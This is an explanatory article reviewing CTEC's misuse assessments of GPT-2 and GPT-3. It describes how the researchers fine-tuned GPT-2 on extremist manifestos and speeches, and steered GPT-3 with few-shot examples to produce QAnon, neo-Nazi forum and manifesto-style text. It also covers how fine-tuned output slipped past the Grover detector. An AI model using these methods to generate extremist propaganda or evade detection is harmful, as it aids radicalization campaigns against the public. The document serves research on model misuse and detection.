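# How CTEC assessed the misuse of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3

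## CTEC, the staged release of GPT-2 and the terms of access

In 2019 and 2020 the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) studied how extremists might misuse two text-writing AI systems, GPT-2 and GPT-3. CTEC is a small research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, a graduate school in Monterey, California. OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that built both systems, gave CTEC access for a misuse assessment, which is a study of what harm people with bad intentions could do with a model, and how easily. The work is an early example of an AI developer letting outside specialists in a particular danger examine a model before its public release.

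### Language models and GPT-2

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. It writes by adding a word and repeating the prediction. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions improve. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size, and their trained values are called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it without asking its maker. Because the maker has no practical way to get the copies back, publishing weights is close to irreversible, which is why OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 attracted so much attention.

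OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the full model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages, which OpenAI collected by following links that Reddit users had rated well. A user typed an opening and GPT-2 continued it in a similar style, sometimes staying coherent for a page or more. It produced a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical or esoteric subjects. It also made mistakes about the world, such as describing fires that burned under water.

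OpenAI also pointed to fine-tuning as a way around some of these limits. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen texts so that its output resembles them. OpenAI had used Amazon reviews to make a version of GPT-2 that wrote reviews with a given star rating. For anyone worried about extremists, this was probably the more important demonstration, because the writings of a small violent movement are an esoteric subject that GPT-2 might imitate poorly without fine-tuning.

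OpenAI published only a much smaller version in February. It withheld the larger models' weights, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use them to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its list of possible misuses included misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. The list did not mention terrorist or extremist groups. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right and that other researchers had the skill to reproduce its results. It hoped to gain time for a discussion of the consequences.

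### Four releases in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach "staged release", which meant publishing the model in steps, smaller versions first, so that people could study the risks between steps. It also added a plan to share the larger versions privately with selected partners.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Approximate share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | 8% |
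| May | 355M | 23% |
| August | 774M | 50% |
| November | 1.5B | 100% |

(OpenAI's posts from the first half of the year give the three smaller sizes as 117M, 345M and 762M. They are the same models.)

When deciding on the May step, OpenAI judged that the 355M model carried more risk of misuse than the 124M model but substantially less than the full one, and that many other groups could already train something similar. It also considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human effort the process still needed, and any signs of actual misuse. It said it was still uncertain about several of these points. A centre that knew how extremists worked could help with some of them, particularly who would bother to use such a tool and for what.

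Some people doubted that the delay helped much. MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), quoted Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated an open version of GPT-2. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by such models. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the work was too easy to replicate for a staged release to help much in this case, but saw some value in the precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society body to which OpenAI belonged, was more positive, calling the staged release "a useful experiment".

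Huyen's objection applies to misuse assessments too. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. If a partner had reported an alarming result, OpenAI could have withheld its own weights for longer, but it could not have stopped those groups from publishing theirs. Private sharing partly answers Cohen's objection, since it gave the full model to some people working on detection and misuse, but only those OpenAI had chosen.

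In August, OpenAI said that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M version could plausibly change that plan. Release was therefore the default, and a partner would have had to find something serious to alter it. OpenAI released the full model in November.

### CTEC and its researchers

CTEC was about a year old when the partnership became public. The Middlebury Institute had formed it in the fall of 2018 by reviving and renaming an earlier centre for terrorism research, with Jason Blazakis as the new director. According to the institute, Blazakis came from the US State Department, where he had run the office that dealt with terrorist financing and the formal designation of terrorist groups, and had advised the Secretary of State on sanctions. He gave the centre three areas of work: threat finance and sanctions,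 extremist messaging and terrorist use of the internet, and the role of special operations forces. The GPT-2 project was part of the messaging work.

Alex Newhouse helped start the centre while he was a graduate student at the Institute. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists his work there from January 2019, including a data platform for tracking hate and violence on social video sites and a glossary of right-wing terminology, slang and images. Throughout 2019 he also worked in data governance at Sony's PlayStation business. Kris McGuffie joined as deputy director, in a post that the Sarah Scaife Foundation paid for, and managed more than a dozen student and alumni researchers, as Gudbergsdottir reported for the Institute. She researched violent and radicalizing language online. All three are credited on the GPT-2 paper that CTEC contributed to OpenAI's technical report, and McGuffie and Newhouse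 wrote the later paper on GPT-3.

The published announcements do not specify what will happen to CTEC after 2027. Middlebury decided in August 2025 to close the Institute's residential degree programmes by summer 2027, and Soka University of America agreed in 2026 to buy the Monterey campus. In *Middlebury to conclude graduate programs in Monterey, California*, Baucom promised to keep research centres that were "self-sustaining" but named only the one for nonproliferation. CTEC was still publishing in August 2026, with Blazakis as its executive director.

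### What a terrorism centre could judge

McGuffie described the centre's particular skill in a lecture that The Middlebury Campus covered in *Middlebury alums talk online extremism* (2020). She explained that online extremists adapt their language to get past the moderators of large platforms, and that they often pack references to several ideologies into one short phrase. People in those networks understand such phrases easily, but outsiders mostly cannot.

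McGuffie analyzed one antisemitic post to show how this works. It first addressed the reader directly and suggested that someone had conditioned their reactions, then made its conspiracy claims. She said the order mattered because the opening casts the reader as a pawn who lacks information, so the claims that follow seem to be the missing truth. CTEC had a project that analyzed posts in this way to work out which ideologies lay behind which phrases.

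A machine-learning laboratory has no particular training in the ideologies of violent movements. It can measure whether generated text is fluent and how often a detection program catches it, and it can pay members of the public to say whether a passage seems believable. But these tests can't establish whether a page written in the manner of a violent movement gets the ideology right or blends two factions that despise each other, or whether a follower would take it for the real thing. A machine-learning engineer could easily be impressed by a page that a member of the movement would laugh at, or dismiss apparent nonsense that was full of meaning to its intended readers. Either mistake would distort a decision about release.

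The centre also knew something about how propaganda already worked without language models. The lecture included the case of one account that had posted 50,000 times in 12 hours, with bots to amplify its message. Posting at that volume was evidently easy before GPT-2 existed. To make much difference, a language model would have to add something else, perhaps text that varied from post to post or sustained an argument. People who knew the material would need to judge whether it could.

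### The four partnerships

OpenAI named its partners in August 2019, when it released the 774M model. The partners were to study both that model and the full version, which was still unreleased.

- Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to disinformation that language models produce.
- CTEC explored how terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2 online.
- The University of Oregon developed "bias probes", tests for biases in the model's output.
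- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's output after someone had fine-tuned it on specialised text, and whether a detector built for one language model would work on another.

CTEC's assignment was the only one among the four partners' that specified who the misusers would be. In the Cornell work, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a real disinformation operation might. The results are useful evidence about general readers and ordinary news, but they are little help in predicting how someone already partly drawn into an extremist movement would respond.

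CTEC's work overlapped more with the Texas team's. OpenAI's own research suggested that detection programs were right in the low to mid 90s per cent of the time, that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy, and that fine-tuning lowered accuracy further. CTEC expected extremists to use fine-tuning. In CTEC's announcement, Newhouse said the team was looking at how extreme actors might fine-tune language models to expand their information operations, public relations and radicalization efforts.

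The published announcements do not show whether CTEC or OpenAI made the first approach. In May, OpenAI had published an open invitation, with an online form, to researchers working on detection, bias and publication norms and to organisations that language models might affect. CTEC could have responded to it, or OpenAI could have sought out a centre that studies terrorism.

The announcements do not mention money either. Newhouse's CV lists grants from Middlebury and the Department of Homeland Security but none from OpenAI. It also records that, in the fall of 2018, he built the centre's first project to win funding from a technology company, which it does not name, and that he later raised money for CTEC by developing clients in the technology industry. The project predates GPT-2's announcement and is not evidence that OpenAI paid CTEC. But industry funding gave CTEC a general interest in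 being on good terms with technology companies, which is relevant to judging its independence.

### The model-sharing agreement

OpenAI also published its legal agreement for sharing models, which it hoped other organisations would use, and a summary of the main terms. The terms described below come from that summary and are the standard ones OpenAI offered its partners. CTEC's own contract may have differed.

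A partner could use the model only for purposes that OpenAI had approved. This protected the staged release, which would have ended if a partner had shared the weights or used them for something else. It also gave the partner some protection, since a centre that trains a model to imitate terrorists will want a document showing that it had permission. The difficulty is that research on misuse tends to change direction. Someone studying propaganda may notice halfway through that the model is better at something else, and would then need OpenAI's approval before following it up.

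A report every four weeks made sense for OpenAI, which was deciding on releases every few months and could not wait for finished papers, but it was a burden for a centre staffed largely by students. Frequent reports also let the developer see and respond to weak or half-formed results long before anyone else. An assessor who knows this may start to shape the work around the developer's likely response, even if both sides act in good faith.

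Partners had to send OpenAI any paper for a safety review 30 days before they submitted it. This was a sensible precaution, because a paper on misuse can easily turn into a set of instructions. But only about three months separated the August release from the November one, so the review period alone could use up a third of the time in which a public finding might have influenced the outcome. OpenAI did include preliminary results from its partners in its August report. But when CTEC announced its finished report on GPT-2, it directed readers to OpenAI's blog post about "today's release", which suggests that outsiders got the full findings at about the same time as the model.

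No partner could publish without OpenAI's written consent, and OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. This limit was the best protection an assessor had in the arrangement, because it stopped OpenAI from blocking a paper for being embarrassing or commercially awkward. How much it protected them depends on how broadly one reads "safety", since nearly everything in a misuse assessment is a safety matter. Showing that a method of abuse works both warns the public and helps abusers, and OpenAI, whose product was being tested, decided which mattered more. There is no sign that OpenAI blocked anything CTEC wrote, but an assessor who needs the developer's consent to publish is less independent, even if the developer always gives it.

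The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. If the weights leaked from a partner's computers, the partner could owe any amount. This had some logic, since a leak would have been irreversible and the partner was the one in a position to prevent it. But it put a heavy risk on people who were doing OpenAI a service, and it would tend to screen out anyone without an institution behind them. All four partners OpenAI named were at universities or, in CTEC's case, a graduate institute belonging to a college. An independent researcher with the same knowledge of extremist language would have had good reason not to sign.

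## The GPT-2 test: training the model on extremist texts

CTEC described its test in *The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda*, a short paper by Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie dated October 2019. OpenAI published it as an appendix to its technical report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019). CTEC fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist movements, then checked whether the output stuck to each movement's ideas and whether an existing detection program could catch it.

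### The threat CTEC had in mind

CTEC thought extremists might care less about fake news, the focus of much of the public worry about GPT-2, than about commentary on current events. Extremists already try to swamp discussions under popular YouTube videos, on Reddit and 4chan, and in Facebook groups. CTEC argued that a post written for this purpose only has to respond roughly to the one before it, as long as it promotes their ideology.

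CTEC's researchers thought an extremist group could use generated text to introduce potential recruits to its ideology, or to signal to existing members by dropping very extreme text into an otherwise normal conversation. They hypothesized that fine-tuning a model on manifesto-length texts could produce a tool that kept the ideology of the originals while varying the wording. The variation matters because a moderator can easily block exact copies.

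This is mainly a claim about scale, and as such it has held up fairly well. A 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, concludes that generative AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient and easier to scale up, but finds limited evidence that it fundamentally changes terrorism.

### Four collections of texts, four models

A fine-tuned model keeps its general command of English while picking up the vocabulary, style and subjects of the new texts. Fine-tuning takes far less text and computing power than training a model from scratch, so a small group could attempt it. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) report in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* that CTEC's training took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine.

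CTEC made one fine-tuned model for each ideology.

| Ideology | Source texts |
|---|---|
| White supremacism | Manifestos by five right-wing terrorists |
| Jihadist Islamism | English translations of several years of speeches by Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then leader of the Islamic State |
| Anarchism | 22 issues of a radical environmentalist magazine, a book on anarchism and other minor works |
| Marxism-Leninism | Works by Lenin and Mao, Muammar Gaddafi's *Green Book* and a 1988 treatise by Peru's Shining Path |

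These collections are not very comparable. The white supremacist one contains recent texts that had already inspired imitators. The Marxist-Leninist one is mostly political philosophy by people who ran states, because CTEC found few modern works by non-state groups. It also includes Gaddafi's book, which rejects both communism and capitalism. The jihadist collection contains one man's speeches in translation, so the model trained on it may reflect him and his translators more than the jihadist movement.

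The team gave every model the same opening, an unfinished sentence on a general political theme that would suit any of the four ideologies. It then used the last sentence of the model's answer as the next opening, did this three times, and joined the four pieces into one text. Each model produced about 50 of these chained texts, plus several dozen samples with no opening.

CTEC wanted to see how well GPT-2 recalled information and stayed coherent over a longer stretch of text. Chaining is a poor test of recall because each new piece started from a single sentence and the model had no access to anything earlier. It is a better test of whether fine-tuning kept the model's output consistent with its ideology when the prompt gave it little context.

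### Measuring ideology by vocabulary

Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie considered an "ideology score" hard to construct and often imprecise, so they measured vocabulary instead. Their main tool was tf-idf, short for "term frequency-inverse document frequency", which picks out the words that are distinctive of one document in a collection. In its basic form the score is:

tf-idf = (times the word occurs in the document) × log(number of documents ÷ number of documents containing the word)

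Suppose there are five documents. A word like "the" occurs in all five, so its second factor is log(5 ÷ 5) and its score is zero, however common it is. A word that occurs 40 times in one document and never in the others scores 40 × log 5, or about 64 with natural logarithms.

The team listed the ten highest-scoring terms for each model. The original GPT-2's terms covered many subjects, while each fine-tuned model's terms matched the ideology it was trained on. The team concluded that GPT-2 "relatively quickly integrates the nuances of the ideology" in its training texts. However, they published no measurements from different stages of training, so "quickly" is their impression.

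They also used Latent Semantic Analysis to assign each output one of four topics. This method reduces each text's word counts to a few dimensions, based on which words tend to occur together, so that texts with similar vocabulary end up close to each other. The researchers saw clear clusters along ideological lines.

Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a related method, treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. It derives the lists without labels showing which model wrote each text. The result was weaker than the authors' summary of a "clear division" suggests. Two of the lists are recognisably Marxist-Leninist and jihadist, respectively. A third consists mostly of everyday words such as "say", "time" and "make", and the last contains both "european" and "anarchist". The authors acknowledged that right-wing extremism was not immediately apparent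 among the topics. This is a significant gap because the white supremacist texts were most closely tied to recent attacks in the West.

A more basic problem with all three methods is that, in their usual form, they ignore word order. Shuffling the words of every output into gibberish would leave the scores unchanged. The scores would also be excellent if the models had copied passages from their training texts. The researchers said they had limited the training to prevent overfitting, where a model learns its texts too closely, but they reported no check for copied passages. The measurements therefore show that fine-tuning changed what the models wrote about, as it would have with texts on another subject, but they can't establish that the models argued for anything.

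### What the outputs were like

CTEC assessed the models' arguments by reading the output. It found the messaging "fairly consistent" with each model's sources but acknowledged a small number of inconsistencies. In the most interesting one, the white supremacist model spent several lines attacking imperialism and Christianity, apparently on behalf of the radical left, before returning to hostility towards Islam. CTEC traced this to a manifesto whose writer had set out common arguments against Christianity to refute them. The model had evidently picked up those arguments without the signs that the writer opposed them. A sympathetic reader might well notice such a lapse, but a count of distinctive words would not reveal it.

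The samples chosen for publication vary a good deal. The Marxist-Leninist one is the most convincing, a dry and fairly coherent warning about wrong positions within the workers' movement. The jihadist one has the right religious vocabulary but drifts into garbled names and a baffling remark about someone's teeth. The anarchist one reads like a magazine article on income inequality, with survey figures and comparisons between countries, some of which contradict each other. It also associates left-wing governments with higher inequality, a strange point for an anarchist tract.

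CTEC's staff were well qualified to judge this material, and their impression that it was mostly coherent deserves some weight. But they did not report how many of the roughly 200 chained texts they considered usable, so it is hard to say how much work the tool would save a propagandist, who would have to read the output and sort the usable texts from the rest.

The format of the outputs also fits the threat model badly. CTEC was worried about comments in online conversations, but it trained GPT-2 on manifestos, speeches and books, and generated long monologues. McGuffie and Newhouse later acknowledged that the model trained on shooters' manifestos always kept a manifesto's tone and grammar. Text like that would be easy to spot in a chat about a music video, whatever its ideology. McGuffie and Newhouse also called each model "brittle", meaning that a white supremacist model could not easily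 be modified to write Islamist text.

### The detection test

The second half of the study used Grover, a system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that both writes and detects fake news articles. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that Grover could tell its own articles from real ones with 92% accuracy after training on 5,000 examples. Its accuracy on news written by the largest GPT-2 was 96%. But when the detector had seen only a few examples from the generator it was tested on, and none from a similar one, its accuracy was around 50%, no better than chance.

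CTEC ran its texts through the public web version of Grover, which had not been trained on the fine-tuned models' output. Grover was much less accurate on the fine-tuned models' texts than on the original GPT-2's, though it still labelled nearly all the human-written texts correctly. CTEC concluded that detecting fake extremist text in real time was unrealistic for the time being.

Other results from the same year only partly support CTEC's result. Solaiman and colleagues reported a much smaller drop when OpenAI used the original GPT-2 as a detector, with accuracy falling from between 83% and 85% to 76% after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews. They also described a study by Adelani and colleagues, who fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write fake reviews and found that Grover detected the Amazon ones with 97% accuracy. So fine-tuning doesn't always defeat Grover. Grover's training on news articles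 may partly explain CTEC's result, since speeches and manifestos look very different from news. CTEC's design could not separate the effect of the genre from the effect of the fine-tuning.

The near-perfect score on human text is also weak evidence that the detector works, because a detector that labelled everything "human" would score 100% on human text and catch no machine text. Grover did catch a small percentage of the machine texts. CTEC's researchers argued that if experts can trust the detector's verdict on human writing, then even one or two per cent of "machine" labels for a particular person or network is enough for reasonable suspicion that a language model is in use. OpenAI repeated this argument when it announced the full model.

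Whether the argument works depends on the false-alarm rate, the share of human posts that the detector wrongly labels as machine-written. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an account has published 1,000 posts and the detector flags 20 of them, or 2%. The table shows how many flags to expect if a person wrote every post, assuming each post is an independent trial.

| False-alarm rate (invented) | Flags expected by chance in 1,000 human posts | Chance of 20 or more flags |
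|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | practically zero |
| 1% | 10 | about 1 in 300 |
| 2% | 20 | about 1 in 2 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the 20 flags would be very strong evidence and CTEC's reasoning would be right. At 1%, they would still be worth examining if investigators were already looking at this account, but a platform that screened 10,000 innocent accounts of this size would find about 30 with at least 20 flags by chance. If the detector flagged only 10 posts, the lower end of CTEC's "one or two percent", a 1% false-alarm rate would be enough to explain all of them.

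A small sample isn't enough to distinguish these cases. If a detector makes no mistakes on 100 human texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, using a 95% confidence limit. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 human texts with no mistakes. CTEC described its sample as small, and "near-100%" accuracy is compatible with any of the rates in the table.

Real posts are not independent either. Someone who writes in a stilted way, or keeps pasting the same slogans, may trigger the detector repeatedly. Adding up weak signals over many posts is still a good idea, but an investigator would first need to run the detector on many posts known to be written by people in the same community. Zellers and colleagues wanted humans to stay involved in such decisions, partly because a detector might flag real news as machine-generated.

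### What the study left out

CTEC did not state which size of GPT-2 it fine-tuned, and it did not compare sizes. This limited the study's value to OpenAI, which was deciding whether to release the 1.5B model. The 774M model was already public by October 2019, so OpenAI needed to know whether the 1.5B model would produce better propaganda. If both had done equally well, withholding the larger one would have done little against this threat.

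The study had no human raters either, apart from the authors. Yet Solaiman and colleagues say CTEC "confirmed" that fine-tuning on narrower datasets tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human. CTEC's paper contains no data on how human the texts seemed. The sentence crediting CTEC was already in the August version of OpenAI's report, and in October CTEC still described its survey of readers as a plan. CTEC may have passed on an early finding in one of its regular reports to OpenAI, but the published evidence doesn't support the word "confirmed".

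CTEC later described its own work generously too. The Middlebury Institute's notice for an online talk, *How AI and Deepfakes Will Amplify Terrorist Propaganda*, said the centre had "discovered and measured" the potential for industrial-scale production of extremist propaganda. The 2019 paper measured vocabulary and detection, but not how much propaganda a group could produce, at what cost, or how that compared with people writing it themselves.

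CTEC planned two studies to fill some of these gaps. In one, linguists at the Institute would look for contradictions, odd style and other signs of fake text. In the other, a survey, extremism experts and lay readers would try to tell real extremist texts from fake ones, score them for coherence, fluency and style, and describe what they argued. CTEC does not appear to have published either study, and McGuffie and Newhouse cite no results from them when they summarise the GPT-2 work.

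Another team later ran a study similar to the expert half of the survey. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a guide from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes how the team fine-tuned a model on extremist writing and showed the results to academics who had published on that kind of language. The academics attributed 87% of the fake Islamic State paragraphs to the Islamic State, compared with 86% of the real ones. When the team warned the academics that a language model had written some of the texts, they did only slightly better than guessing. *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (Baele, 2024) presents the work as the first rigorous evaluation of its kind. The CREST guide had described the potential of fine-tuning for this purpose as "unevaluated", which overlooks CTEC's 2019 paper but is fair if evaluation means asking readers.

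These results support CTEC's suspicion that fine-tuned text could pass as genuine, at least in single paragraphs. They also show roughly how much of the output was credible, which CTEC's study did not report. Even the best version of the process generated a lot of what the researchers called "junk". Most of the remaining text became credible only after someone who knew the jargon made small corrections, and longer texts needed more corrections.

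In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, ran the closest thing to a trial of CTEC's comment-thread scenario. He fine-tuned a model on posts from 4chan's far-right politics board and let it post there. His bots made about 30,000 posts in a few days, according to *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022). The board's users took a few days to recognize the bots, partly because they constantly suspect government agents of posting there and had to tell the two apart.

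## The GPT-3 study: early access, prompts and findings

CTEC's second study tested GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the full GPT-2. OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, but it kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let approved users send it text through an API, which returned the model's continuation. McGuffie and Newhouse found that GPT-3 could produce extremist text from a few typed examples, whereas GPT-2 had needed hours of training. They also concluded that such text could help radicalize people, but their tests only partly supported this much larger claim.

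### From pilot to open sign-up

OpenAI (2020) named researchers at the Middlebury Institute among the users of its private beta when it launched the API on June 11, 2020. VentureBeat reported the same day that the researchers had piloted the API before the launch. Neither OpenAI nor VentureBeat said when their access began, but in a September post that Gizmodo Australia quoted, Newhouse wrote that he and McGuffie had spent "the last few months" experimenting with GPT-3.

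| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before June 11, 2020 | Middlebury researchers pilot the API |
| June 11, 2020 | OpenAI launches the API as a private beta |
| September 9, 2020 | CTEC publishes its GPT-3 paper |
| September 15, 2020 | A copy of the paper appears on a preprint server |
| September 18, 2020 | OpenAI updates its launch post and mentions results from Middlebury |
| November 18, 2021 | OpenAI ends the waiting list |

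The findings came out on September 9, according to CTEC's news round-up, three months after the API's launch and 14 months before any developer in a supported country could sign up and start experimenting immediately. Even then, as Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) explained, developers needed OpenAI's approval before running a large application.

### The Academic Access Program

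McGuffie and Newhouse credited the Academic Access Program, through which OpenAI let selected researchers use GPT-3. OpenAI mentioned the programme on its launch page in July 2020 but had no results to report. By its September update, it had results from Middlebury, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI described the number of researchers as "very limited", although tens of thousands had applied. It was giving priority to work on fairness and representation, so a terrorism centre that applied that autumn might well have waited a long time.

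Toby Shevlane studied the API for an Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. Shevlane reports that academic access was free and that the application form listed potential misuse among its topics. A few months after the launch, researchers at more than 15 universities were using the API. They did not receive the weights, so they could not inspect the model's inner workings or alter it freely. Some also had to ration their experiments to stay within a quota.

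These limits mattered little for CTEC, which only needed to type prompts and read the answers. They also spared researchers the unlimited liability that partners faced under the 2019 agreement if GPT-2's weights leaked, because API users had no copy of the model's weights.

It is less clear what CTEC had to agree to before publishing. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's launch post mentions any conditions. In its later *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomed research on the API but added that it might "take appropriate actions to protect our users" when a publication dealt with security or misuse. Unlike the 2019 agreement, the policy did not require researchers to get consent first. CTEC may have had the same freedom in 2020, but the later policy doesn't establish that.

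### Steering GPT-3 with examples

GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives. If the text contains three questions, each answered in a certain tone, and then a fourth question, the most likely continuation is an answer in the same tone. This is called few-shot prompting, and a prompt with no examples is called zero-shot. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so a user can switch ideologies by changing the examples. With GPT-2, each new ideology required another 10 to 12 hours of training.

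McGuffie and Newhouse estimated that manipulating GPT-3 was faster "by several magnitudes". The arithmetic is plausible, since a prompt that works in four seconds is 9,000 times faster than a process that takes ten hours. But it leaves out the time a person spends finding good examples and trying different wordings. Shevlane cites later work by Perez and colleagues, who argued that GPT-3's few-shot results depended on that kind of experimenting.

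GPT-3 took less skill to misuse than GPT-2 but was harder to access. Anyone could download GPT-2, while running something like GPT-3 took what McGuffie and Newhouse called "enterprise-scale resources". An extremist would have to get past OpenAI or find an unrestricted copycat model, and McGuffie and Newhouse worried most about copycats.

### The five kinds of test

McGuffie and Newhouse took every sample in the paper from the first or second run of a prompt, to avoid picking only the best. This reduces selection but still allows some. If a model gives a convincing answer 30% of the time (an invented figure), keeping the better of two runs will produce a convincing one 51% of the time (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). The rule also doesn't cover the choice of prompts, and McGuffie and Newhouse don't state in the paper how many they tried.

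They began with factual questions about the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation; QAnon, an American conspiracy theory about a secret cabal; and the Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi group. With no examples to steer it, GPT-3 gave mostly neutral answers, which McGuffie and Newhouse judged generally correct. But it made some bad mistakes. It described Wagner's commander, Dmitry Utkin, as a member of the Russian parliament, though he never held a seat there. It also described James Mason, whose book the Atomwaffen Division revered, as the leader of the American Nazi Party, which he never led. A follower could easily spot an error like that, so the paper's phrase "impressively deep knowledge" overstates GPT-3's grasp of extremist communities.

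The most informative test repeated the QAnon questions after three example questions and answers written from a believer's point of view. Without the examples, GPT-3 had answered that there was no evidence the anonymous poster behind QAnon was a military intelligence official. With them, it answered that the poster was a government insider and denied that QAnon was antisemitic. The questions were the same, so the examples are the obvious cause of the change. Some of the consistency was copying, since one answer repeats a whole sentence from the third example. But GPT-3 also kept to the believer's view on more obscure questions that the examples had not covered, which is harder to explain as copying.

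The next test used threads from Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that ran from 2011 to 2017 and gave rise to the Atomwaffen Division. CTEC removed everything but the text. GPT-3 continued an existing thread in several users' voices, and it started new threads from one-line descriptions. This output resembled the online conversations that CTEC worried about much more than GPT-2's long monologues did. However, of the three new threads in the paper, one has a single reply and the other two are only opening posts, so they are poor evidence that GPT-3 could keep a discussion going.

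For the Russian test, McGuffie and Newhouse gave GPT-3 two real antisemitic comments with English descriptions, then described in English the other comments they wanted. They found the results understandable and ideologically consistent, but with more grammatical problems than in English. Some of the generated comments express fairly ordinary nationalism, and one barely makes sense.

Finally, McGuffie and Newhouse returned to manifestos. Given the opening paragraph of the 2019 El Paso attacker's manifesto, GPT-3 produced polemics in several styles, including those of an anarchist opponent of technology and a "sovereign citizen", someone who rejects all government authority. They called it "highly effective" at this task. They reported no check for memorised passages, although GPT-3 could well have memorised some, because its training data came from the web, where such manifestos circulate.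 CTEC could not have checked thoroughly, since OpenAI had not published the data. One of Shevlane's interviewees complained that this was a problem for GPT-3 research in general, because without the data nobody can be sure that an apparently new output isn't "somewhere on the internet".

Almost all the extremist prompts came from the far right, and the paper has no jihadist text, although jihadism was one of the four ideologies in the GPT-2 test. McGuffie and Newhouse also dropped the vocabulary measurements and the detection test. They reported a "significant improvement" over GPT-2 but didn't give both models the same prompts. The improvement was probably real, especially in the range of formats, but the evidence for it is their own reading of the output.

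### From extremist text to radicalization

To connect the outputs with radicalization, McGuffie and Newhouse took four features from earlier research on how people become committed to violent extremism. In their account, radicalizing content:

- helps to create a strong group identity, with several viewpoints inside a narrow ideology;
- imitates real engagement in what looks like a large movement;
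- enables anonymity, which encourages people to take part more often;
- regularly passes on knowledge and narratives that influence thoughts, feelings and behaviour.

The four features offer a reasonable account of why a forum full of synthetic users might be dangerous, but they are a poor way to grade GPT-3's writing. Anonymity is a property of a message board rather than of a post, and a text's influence depends on who reads it. McGuffie and Newhouse did not score any output on the four features. They nevertheless claim in a heading that the output "reveals radicalization efficacy", which nobody can learn from the output alone.

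CTEC's main warning was that, without safeguards, extremists would probably succeed in using models like GPT-3 with little experimentation. It called OpenAI's preventive measures "strong" but reported no test of them. CTEC had OpenAI's permission, so it could not find out whether OpenAI would have turned away or caught an extremist. The same month, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI was still experimenting with filters for toxic text.

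McGuffie and Newhouse recommended that developers restrict powerful models and supply easy-to-use detection tools with any model open to the public. They wanted governments and civil society groups to teach people about synthetic text, and campaigners to press for responsible use, as they had with facial recognition. They also wanted online communities to place more value on identified and verified sources.

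Most of this is sensible even if GPT-3 never radicalized anyone. But CTEC had concluded a year earlier that detecting fake extremist text in real time was unrealistic, and the new paper does not explain what had changed. The advice about verified sources would also have the least effect on private and anonymous forums, where McGuffie and Newhouse saw the most danger, because users there have little wish to identify themselves.

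### How others described the study

The paper got a lot of attention for a short technical study. CTEC reported that McGuffie and Newhouse had discussed it with The Register, a technology news site, and later noted that Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory had used it in an article for The Atlantic.

Some of the coverage made the results sound worse than they were. VentureBeat wrote that GPT-3's manifestos gave instruction on subjects including "weapons creation". The paper uses that phrase to describe manifestos in general, and none of its sample outputs contains such instructions. Undark's *How Does ChatGPT — and Its Maker — Handle Vaccine Conspiracies?* (2023) presented a statement about QAnon as a troubling answer from GPT-3, but it was apparently the third example CTEC had put in the prompt.

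Stéphane Baele, a political scientist who studies extremist language, made a different pair of mistakes in his guide for CREST. He credited McGuffie and Newhouse with the only serious look at extremist propaganda among existing reviews of language models' risks, but wrote that they had prompted GPT-2, when the prompts in the paper went to GPT-3, and that OpenAI had "commissioned" the assessment. *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter (Baele, 2026), repeated the second mistake.

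The paper mentions the access programme but no commission or payment, and OpenAI called Middlebury an academic partner. Shevlane uses "commission" more loosely, writing that a laboratory can commission research by giving social scientists access to its API. Baele's description is fair in that sense, but most readers would take "commissioned" to mean that OpenAI had chosen the question and paid for the research, and there is no evidence of either.

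### Later evidence on belief, persuasion and use

GPT-3 could radicalize people only if it wrote suitable text, extremists chose to use it, and readers both took the text for genuine and were influenced by it. McGuffie and Newhouse examined only the first of these conditions. They partly acknowledged this gap by recommending a survey on whether people believed synthetic content and how effective it was. They also suggested that extremists' deep distrust of outsiders might make synthetic text less effective.

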